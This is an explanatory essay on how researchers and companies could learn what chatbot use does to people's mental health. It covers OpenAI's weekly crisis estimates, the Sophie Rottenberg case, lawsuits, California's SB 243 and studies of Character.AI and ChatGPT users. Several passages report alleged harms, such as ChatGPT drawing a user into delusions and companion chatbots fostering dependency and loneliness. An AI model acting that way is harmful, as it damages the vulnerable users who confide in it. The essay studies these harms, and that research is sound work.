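Anthropic should choose message recipients at random from everyone who sought personal guidance, including people whose chats its classifiers rated as harmless. Otherwise it wouldn't learn what the classifiers miss. Email would reach people who had stopped using the assistant, but the message shouldn't mention the subject of the chat, since someone else might read it.

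Many people wouldn't reply, which would leave the same kind of uncertainty as missed prompts do. If the company wrote to 10,000 users, 3,000 answered and 150 of those regretted their choice, the regret rate among all 10,000 could be from 1.5% to 71.5%. To narrow the range, the company could phone a few hundred randomly chosen people who hadn't answered.

The company would also need a comparison group, because people regret some of their decisions no matter who advises them. It could have the assistant suggest to a random half of users that they wait until morning before sending a difficult message, then compare how many in each half had regrets a week later.

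Questions about regret won't identify people who have adopted a false belief and are content with it. To find them, the company would have to ask about concrete events, such as whether they had stopped taking a medicine, lost money or cut off a friend. A single follow-up may also come too early. Marta will probably have heard from her sister within a week, but someone who quit a job on an assistant's advice may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

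## Crisis messages in ChatGPT and what happens to the user afterwards

A follow-up question works only if the user is well enough to answer it. Users are least likely to be well enough after the conversations companies worry about most, when they write about suicide or seem to be losing touch with reality. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users have such conversations, but its estimates don't cover what happened to them afterwards.

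### Three weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gives three estimates for the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Platformer converted them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| What the conversation contains | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
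| Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added into a total, because the same person can show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, under a broader definition that includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 0.05% would be about 9 million a week.

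OpenAI called these figures initial and warned that they could change materially. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. That number is the earlier 0.15% rate multiplied by 900 million users, so it isn't evidence that the problem has grown.

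The rates are also hard to measure because the conversations are rare. A classifier that catches most of the real cases will also flag people who are in no danger. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million users express suicidal intent in a given week. If the classifier catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people, the measured rate will be 0.15%. The measured rate would be the same if 3,000 people had expressed intent and the classifier had caught half of them with no false alarms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the error rates needed to tell these cases apart.

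### What the rate leaves open

Suicidal thoughts were common long before ChatGPT. Platformer, citing the American advocacy group National Alliance on Mental Illness, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The much smaller 0.15% figure measures something different, so the two can't be compared directly.

The 12.6% covers a year, while the 0.15% covers a week. The yearly share of ChatGPT users who write about suicide would still be 0.15% if the same people did so every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if different people did so each week. The survey also counted serious thoughts of suicide, while OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, which are less common. The survey covered young adults in one country, while ChatGPT has users of many ages all over the world. Survey respondents were asked about suicide, whereas ChatGPT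 users have to raise the subject themselves.

Even a perfectly matched comparison wouldn't show whether ChatGPT makes suicidal crises more or less likely. The rate among its users could be high because people already in crisis turn to it, or low because most users in crisis never mention it. The following table gives three invented situations that would look identical in the log.

| Effect of the assistant on crises | Users in crisis that week | Share of them who write about it explicitly | Rate in the log |
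|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| More common | 1.2% | 12.5% | 0.15% |
| Less common | 0.8% | 18.75% | 0.15% |

Among 800 million users, the second and third rows differ by 3.2 million people in crisis every week. As with Marta's low moods, the log contains only the product of two unknown quantities. In the first row, 6.8 million people are in crisis but write nothing explicit about it.

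Those silent users may include many of the people in greatest danger. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in a mental health journal, Morrin (2026) observes that the highest-risk psychiatric patients are sometimes the ones who say the least. Other patients sound disorganized and out of touch with reality but pose no risk to anyone.

OpenAI knows more about how ChatGPT responds to crisis messages than about what happens to users afterwards. In its October announcement, it estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. A later post on recognizing risk that builds up over time reported a 39% improvement in such cases. Both figures rate only the text ChatGPT wrote. Even judging the text is difficult, since the clinicians who rated replies for the October announcement agreed with each other only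 71% to 77% of the time.

A reply can also follow the guidelines without helping. Morrin discusses the abrupt refusals that some chatbots give when a user mentions suicide. Research on crisis lines has found that people often improve during contact with a supporter, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. Nobody has shown that a particular chatbot rule does harm in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to learn whether users contacted someone else after a refusal, how they slept that night and what they did the next day.

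### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) and later gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT.

Rottenberg moved in with her parents in the fall of 2024, when her mental health began to worsen. She used ChatGPT mostly as a personal assistant, for recipes, job applications and ideas for naming a puppy. She had also given it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Over several months she told it about her suicidal thoughts, and around early November she wrote that she was planning to end her life. She also wrote that she was seeing a human therapist but wasn't being truthful with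 her.

The people around her saw none of these messages. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find the therapist, and her parents had put her in touch with doctors. In the mornings, Reiley could tell that her daughter had been on her phone for a while, but it didn't occur to her that Rottenberg was spending hours chatting with an AI. The therapist did not know that Rottenberg was suicidal. The family found the log in July, five months after she died.

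NPR's title overstates her silence. According to The New York Times essay, she told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but she also told them not to worry and described the crisis as temporary, so they knew about the danger but not how severe it was.

ChatGPT's log, by contrast, held her frankest account of what she was thinking, but her appointments and her talk with her parents in December took place outside it. ChatGPT suggested that she contact 988, the US crisis lifeline, which takes calls and texts. NPR reports that it is unclear whether she did.

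If OpenAI had been making its weekly estimates at the time, they would have included Rottenberg in the weeks when she wrote explicitly about her plans. They would not have included her in a week when she wrote only about recipes and cover letters, even if she was in as much danger as before. Her death would also have removed her from the count, as recovery would have.

Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people and might still be alive. She also writes in her essay that the chatbot's tips may have helped somewhat. ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Rottenberg to seek professional help, but Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thinks it should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. These judgments are informed, but nobody can observe whether Rottenberg would have confided in her best friend, or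 in anyone, without a chatbot.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that lets a user name a person to notify in a crisis, if that person agrees. When ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it encourages the user to get in touch with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice without details of the chat.

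Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that users can get around the feature by opening another account, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's stress. OpenAI said adoption had been good but gave no numbers. As OpenAI described the feature to NPR, information goes only from ChatGPT to the contact. A company that wanted to know whether the notices help would also have to ask contacts, with the user's consent, whether they had checked in and what they found.

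### Looking back from clinics, courts and newsrooms

Researchers can also start with people who became ill and look for chatbot use in their medical records. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. They also found notes about patients who had used chatbots constructively.

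The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with a note about possible harm at any time over a period of years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users whose messages raised concern in a single week.

The true number of affected patients could be much higher, because the search could find chatbot use only if a clinician had written it down. Rottenberg's therapist, for example, would probably have had no chatbot use to record. Chatbots also may not have caused some of the harm in the notes, since a patient who is becoming manic may chat more because of the mania.

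Morrin proposes a system in which clinicians would report suspected cases, consenting patients would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. This system could find many more cases than a panel survey, since in any given week a panel of 2,000 ChatGPT users would include only about three of the people counted in OpenAI's suicide estimate.

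Lawsuits can also link a user's chats to what happened to them afterwards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he started using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what would have happened without ChatGPT, which even a complete log can't settle.

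Seven other parties sued OpenAI in November 2025. Fortune (2025) describes the suit by Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario, who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions after he had used it as a tool for more than two years. He alleges that this harmed his finances, reputation and mental health, and that he had no earlier mental illness. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that a court had coordinated several such cases into one proceeding in California, and that the initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

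Court files can't show how common such harm is. People generally sue only after something terrible has happened, and families can sue only if they know about the chats. Rottenberg's parents found the log and decided not to sue, so her case isn't among the lawsuits. Court files also leave out cases where a chatbot persuaded someone to see a doctor, because those give no one a reason to sue.

Journalists have found some cases that never reached a court. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters learned of these outcomes by investigating individual cases. Like lawsuits, this reporting can establish that serious harm followed some conversations, but not how often that happens or whether the conversations caused the harm.

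The same investigation found that OpenAI at first missed the scale of the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes a team that was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Raine family's claim about flagged messages, since software can score a message for self-harm without anyone studying such messages across the whole service.

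Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to read. If 9 million messages a week contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, OpenAI would need about 3,750 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, to spend one minute on each message.

Reading more chats would help OpenAI find people in danger, but reviewers would still have trouble learning what happened to them afterwards. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but it means that police records would be of little use for following up the cases OpenAI had seen.

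### A California law that counts referrals

A California law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, will soon require companies to report some of their crisis data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. A general assistant like ChatGPT may well fit that definition.

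Under the law, a company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Starting on July 1, 2027, companies must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. As signed, the law requires each report to include:

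- the number of times the company issued a crisis referral in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office must publish the data on its website. The first reports will therefore cover referrals made in 2026.

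These reports will give the public regular figures that companies have so far released only when they chose to. But the figures count referrals made in the chat, and the law doesn't require companies to find out what happened to the user afterwards. If ChatGPT gives someone a hotline number, the count goes up by one whether they call it and recover or ignore it and come to harm.

The counts will also be hard to compare. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis. One shows each person the hotline number once and reports 1,000 referrals, while the other shows it after every worrying message, an average of ten times per person, and reports 10,000. The second count is ten times as high even though the same number of people are in crisis, and it doesn't show that the second company is ten times as careful. A company's count could also rise from one year to the next because it gained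 users or started using a more sensitive classifier.

The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. That could make detection more consistent, but it won't help with people who write nothing about those thoughts. To protect privacy, the law also bars companies from including personal information or anything beyond the listed items in the reports, so a company with good data on outcomes would have to publish it elsewhere.

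Legislators could make the reports more useful, without requiring names, by asking for the number of different people who received a referral. Someone who received repeated notices would then be counted only once. The number who tapped the hotline link would be a little closer to an outcome, though it wouldn't show whether they talked to a counselor. Companies could also ask a random sample of consenting users, some days later, whether they had contacted anyone, and report how many didn't reply.

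Crisis lines could ask callers, once any immediate danger had passed, whether a chatbot had suggested the call. Comparing the number who say yes with the number of people who received a referral would give a rough estimate of how many referrals lead to a call. This estimate would be too low, because some callers wouldn't want to say and counselors wouldn't always have a chance to ask.

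## Following chatbot users for a year

Loneliness can build up over months, and logs don't show it if the user never mentions it. Researchers can ask about it directly in a survey, but a single survey is hard to interpret. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found less loneliness among people who used AI for companionship. By contrast, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found lower well-being among Americans who sought companionship on Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters, simulated romantic partners and mentors.

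In both surveys, chatbot use may have affected how people felt, or how they felt may have affected whether they used a chatbot. A longitudinal panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly over months or years, can at least show which change came first.

### Loneliness first or chatting first

Suppose Marta answers a survey every four months. She rates her loneliness from 1 to 7 and reports how many evenings a week she chats with a chatbot for company. The table gives two versions of her year.

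| | January | May | September | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loneliness rises first** | | | | |
| Loneliness | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evenings of chat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Chatting rises first** | | | | |
| Loneliness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Evenings of chat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the May answers differ. A researcher who surveyed Marta once, in September, would learn that she was lonely and chatted a lot, but not how that came about.

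With a whole panel, researchers can estimate both directions using a pair of equations called a cross-lagged model:

loneliness now = *c*₁ × loneliness last time + *g* × chatbot use last time

chatbot use now = *c*₂ × chatbot use last time + *h* × loneliness last time

Each equation also has an error term for everything the model leaves out. If *g* is positive, people who use chatbots more are later lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *h* is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

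With three or more surveys, researchers can also compare each person with their own average, as they do with mood prompts. But events during the year can still mislead the researchers. If Marta's relationship ends in April, she may start chatting in May and lose touch with the friends she shared with her partner by September. Researchers would then attribute some of her loneliness to the chatbot when the breakup caused it.

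Surveys four months apart also can't detect relief that lasts an evening, like the relief companion chatbots gave in short trials.

### A year of surveys in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tested both directions in a 12-month panel of adults. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Of these participants, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about a third completed only one or two.

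In each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including companionship, regular social conversations and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. Marta's chat about the quarrel with her sister might count under this broad definition, so the results don't apply only to people with an AI friend or partner.

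Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed.

| Measure | Is loneliness followed by more chatbot use? | Is more chatbot use followed by loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| One question on feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

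In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn attributes the difference to the stability of the two measures. People's sense of connection to others is part of a lasting self-image, while feelings of isolation come and go. "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image," Dunn says of chatbot use. On this view, the single question about isolation is better for detecting a modest effect within a year.

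Measurement error could also produce this pattern, even if chatbots had no effect. Answers to a single question usually contain more random error than an average of answers to several. Adjusting for a noisy measure of earlier loneliness removes only part of that loneliness's influence. Because lonely people use chatbots more, some of the remaining influence then looks like an effect of chatbot use.

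A hypothetical example shows how large this error could be. Suppose true loneliness has a correlation of 0.7 from one survey to the next and 0.3 with chatbot use, but chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. If real differences in loneliness account for 60% of the variation in people's answers, the model will wrongly estimate that chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.07 standard deviations. If they account for 90%, the false effect falls to 0.02, which most panels would be too small to detect.

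Dunn's explanation may still be right. A good test would be to ask several questions about feelings of isolation, which would reduce the noise but still measure something that changes from month to month.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, including breakups, relocations, new relationships and becoming a parent. People who had been through such an event didn't go on to use chatbots more, although a breakup was followed by weaker social connection. This makes the breakup scenario above a less likely explanation for the results, but it doesn't rule out slower changes, such as a developing depression.

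### Who donates their chats

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words.

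Of these participants, 237 also donated their chats, about 465,000 messages in all. A language model found at least one companionship conversation in the chats of 92.9% of donors. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which affection may be part of a story, but the chats still showed a kind of use that was mostly absent from people's answers about their main reason for using chatbots.

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being by all three measures. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots.

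To donate, participants installed a browser extension that exported their conversations to a file on their own computer. They chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. They received $20 for donating and $4 for the survey.

Only about one participant in five donated, and donors differed from everyone else. According to the table in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the published version of the study, they were more often single, had used Character.AI for longer and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. They also used it less intensively and had lower well-being. (One sentence in the supplement gives donors' use as more intensive, but the table and its caption show the opposite.)

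The researchers tried to correct for these differences with a method called a Heckman selection model. A first equation estimates each person's chance of donating. The second predicts well-being, with an extra term for being a donor:

expected well-being of a donor = usual prediction + *k* × λ

λ is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate. It is about 1.4 for someone with a 20% chance of donating and 0.5 for someone with a 70% chance. An unlikely donor who donates anyway probably had some reason that the survey didn't record, and *k* measures how closely such reasons are related to well-being.

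The correction was fairly weak in this study. The first equation used only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used Character.AI. It left out intensity, willingness to disclose and well-being, although these also predicted who donated. The second equation included the same four characteristics, so the researchers had no variable that influenced donation but not well-being. Without one, the correction depends heavily on the assumption that people's unrecorded reasons follow a bell curve. It also can't recover conversations that donors chose to leave out.

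Researchers can avoid that last problem by asking for complete histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) had 300 people request their ChatGPT conversations under European privacy law and donate them. The histories went back as far as December 2022, long before data collection began in July 2025, so most participants had written most of their messages without expecting researchers to read them. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT briefly and given up.

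### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, recruited in the same way, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Both surveys asked six questions about well-being: life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. Participants also reported how much time they spent with chatbots, how many they confided in and how much chatting had become part of their daily life, which were combined into a score for intensity of use.

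People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. After adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers found no clear direct link between starting intensity and later well-being. But people who used it more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than expected from their earlier answers, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14).

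The researchers then tested whether displacement could explain this link. At the second survey, people who were one standard deviation higher on intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who were one standard deviation higher on time in person had well-being 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that runs through time with other people:

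−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but its role appears to be smaller. It accounted for about −0.02 of the total link of −0.08, leaving −0.06, which was no longer statistically significant. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and statistically significant.

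Even the −0.02 isn't firm evidence of displacement. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. They measured current chatbot use and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed that month might see friends less, chat more and rate life as worse, without the chatbot causing any of it.

To address the timing problem, the researchers simulated each person's use between the surveys by mixing their two answers, although this added no new information about those months. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. That could mean recent use matters most, or that use and well-being simply change together.

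The study also relied on participants' estimates of their daily time using chatbots, and people often estimate their screen time poorly. It measured in-person time with a single question about the past week, and that week may have been unusual.

Chatting with AI can also lead to more contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. If Marta rehearsed an apology and then phoned her sister, her log would contain a long emotional chat, but the chat would have increased her contact with people.

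A randomized trial is a better test than a year-long panel of whether chatbots cause loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on social health in their three-week trial, while Fortune (2026) reports on a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults in which personal chats with AI may have left people lonelier. But the panel covers a much longer period than either trial, and it follows people who chose to use chatbots.

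What people use AI for may be a better warning sign of problematic use than how much they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. It defined problematic use as use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI, including practical ones such as finding information, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

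This suggests that a company could look for users whose requests shift from practical to emotional. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some participants may already have had the problem when they first reported their motives.

### The people who didn't come back

The Character.AI panel lost 743 of its 1,182 participants (63%). Almost 60% of the original group had left Prolific, so the researchers could not reach them. Of the roughly 478 people who remained, 439 (92%) answered, so few can have refused to continue.

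Many of the happiest and heaviest chatbot users left the survey website, so the people who returned were not a random sample. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each additional standard deviation in how intensively people used chatbots at the start, and 27% lower for each additional standard deviation in well-being.

Simple comparisons between the two surveys are misleading because the first covers 1,182 people and the second only 439, who were less happy to begin with. Average life satisfaction, for example, appears to fall sharply, from 4.99 to 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7.

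Zhang and colleagues again used a Heckman model, this time with a better variable, the number of tasks that people had completed on Prolific. This number strongly predicted whether they would return, and there is no obvious reason why it should affect their well-being. The model's first equation also included well-being and intensity at the start.

But no correction can use information about what happened to people after the first survey. If many heavy users made new friends and no longer had time for paid surveys, heavy use would look worse than it is. If many became too depressed to answer, it would look better.

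A much smaller panel shows how a few departures can look like a change of opinion. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports yearly interviews with museum professionals about AI from 2023 to 2026, during which the group shrank from 23 to 19. Those who left included the only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. Resistance seemed to fade in later years, perhaps partly because these two had left.

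The yearly interviews may also have made people think more about AI, or encouraged them to tell a neat story of personal growth. This form of reactivity is called panel conditioning. A panel of chatbot users carries the same risk, because people who report their use and loneliness every four months may start to connect the two.

Studies can avoid high attrition. Suh and colleagues kept 76.5% of their original 149 participants, who had already completed a five-week experiment. An AI company would have a further advantage over researchers who recruit through a survey site, because it could email people who had left.

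### The 108 who quit

Of the 439 people in the second Character.AI survey, 108 had quit the platform. The company's log would show each of them as an inactive account, but the researchers could still ask them how satisfied they were with their lives, how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people.

Zhang and colleagues don't report those answers separately. They recorded the quitters' chatbot use as zero and included them in the main analysis with everyone else. The paper also describes the group in two ways, as people who had stopped using Character.AI and as people who no longer used chatbots. The difference matters because someone who switched from Character.AI to ChatGPT for company still uses a chatbot.

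The existing data would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average well-being between the 108 users who quit and the 331 who continued, if the comparison adjusted for well-being a year earlier. That adjustment would reduce the standard error from about 0.11 standard deviations to about 0.07.

In the study, the odds of still using chatbots a year later roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensely people used them at the start. People who used them mainly for companionship were about as likely to quit as other users.

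Reddit posts give some idea of why people leave. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), the most common reason teenagers gave for wanting to cut back on Character.AI was realizing how much it had harmed their lives. One had quit after spending "the whole summer talking to AI". Others gradually stopped using it once they had new people to talk to, and some left because the app's censorship frustrated them.

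Leaving can also be painful. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the person felt rejected, left completely and described the experience as losing a "virtual companion". According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, people's reactions to losing a companion depend partly on whom they hold responsible and whether they think the loss can be reversed.

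Some people who seem to have quit a chatbot haven't managed to stop using it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes someone who couldn't quit ChatGPT despite repeatedly deleting their account. If that person opened a new account each time, a company could count them as several departures and several new users. The same study found that what helps people stop may depend on how they use chatbots. Making real connections helped in all four cases of people who treated a chatbot as a companion, but in none of the three cases of people who used it for escapist role-play.

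These accounts come from people who felt strongly enough to post. People who simply lost interest have little reason to write about it, but a panel would include them too. Researchers could ask everyone who had stopped why they left, whether they now used another chatbot, and what they did with the time. The answers would also help interpret any difference in well-being, because a teenager who quit after making friends might have become happier even without deleting the app.

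## Two weeks without AI assistants

People who quit a chatbot may differ from those who stay in ways that no survey measures. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who quits. In a deactivation experiment, they pay regular users to give up a product for a set time and compare them with users who keep it.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. Those who went without AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and met more people, although most had been using AI for practical tasks. Several members of the team had worked on the Character.AI surveys. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), the lead author, Dora Zhao, said that companionship is a small part of what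 people use assistants for. Zhao also said that many earlier experiments had measured what happens when people start using AI, and the team wanted to study people who already used it regularly.

### Giving up Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online, more time watching television alone and more time socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

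Before the 2020 presidential election, some of the same researchers ran a much larger version with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one score. The score improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who gave up Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 among those who gave up Instagram, though the Instagram result was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Estimates from seven earlier experiments ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, with a weighted average of 0.11. A systematic review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), also describes results in the field as inconsistent.

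In the larger experiment, software tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who gave up Facebook used it 37 minutes less per day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who gave up Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The 2020 study relied on people's own reports, which suggested a bigger shift to offline activities.

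Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without random assignment. They compared heavier users with lighter ones, and they followed the same people over time, as a panel does. Both methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The year-long chatbot panels depend on similar comparisons, so their results may have the same errors.

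The comparison group in the 2020 election experiment also gave up the product, but only for the first of the six weeks. Everyone therefore knew the study was about quitting and had agreed to quit. If the comparison group had given up nothing, people could more easily have guessed which answers the researchers expected. People who disliked quitting might also have dropped out of one group and not the other.

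### Fourteen days or one

Zhao and colleagues used a shorter version of this design. They recruited people on Prolific who had been using ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They then randomly assigned 306 people to a 14-day break and 319 to a one-day break. The bonus for completing the break was $80 in the first group and $5.71 in the second.

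All participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites during their break. The extension also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone. It couldn't detect the use of another company's assistant on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report that.

Participants completed five surveys over three weeks, starting a week before the break. They also answered 11 daily surveys about their mood, how many people they had met, and how long they had spent socializing and working. They completed another survey two weeks after the break.

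On the last day, the study compared people who had spent two weeks without AI with people who had used it freely on all but one day. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During or at the end of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Number of people met in person | +0.18 | not measured |
| Sense of autonomy | no significant difference | +0.18 |
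| Emotional state | no significant difference | +0.08 (not significant) |
| General well-being | no significant difference | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Time spent working | no significant difference | not measured |

People on the long break also spent more time socializing, and the gap between the groups widened day by day, as we would expect if people needed time to change their habits.

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. A reduction of 0.10 would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The reported *p*-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.046 and a rough 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.01.

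Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3. They could detect a smaller one because they had several answers from each person, and earlier answers account for much of how lonely someone says they are later. But with this standard error, an estimate has to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate it by at least 80%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a break reduces loneliness than of how much it does.

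### Nothing for a classifier to flag

Most participants (84.7%) used AI most often for productivity. According to Dolan, about a fifth had never used it for social purposes, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of their past conversations.

An analyst searching these logs for signs of loneliness or emotional attachment would therefore have set aside almost 97% of the conversations as irrelevant. Those conversations wouldn't have raised any concern, since they were mostly about things people are glad to get help with. Yet giving up AI, which for these people mostly meant giving up practical help, made them less lonely.

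In Marta's first session of the day, the assistant tidies up her letter to the landlord. Without it, she might have shown the letter to a neighbor who rents from the same landlord, and stayed for coffee. A classifier could correctly label the session as help with writing, but the text would contain no sign of the missed visit.

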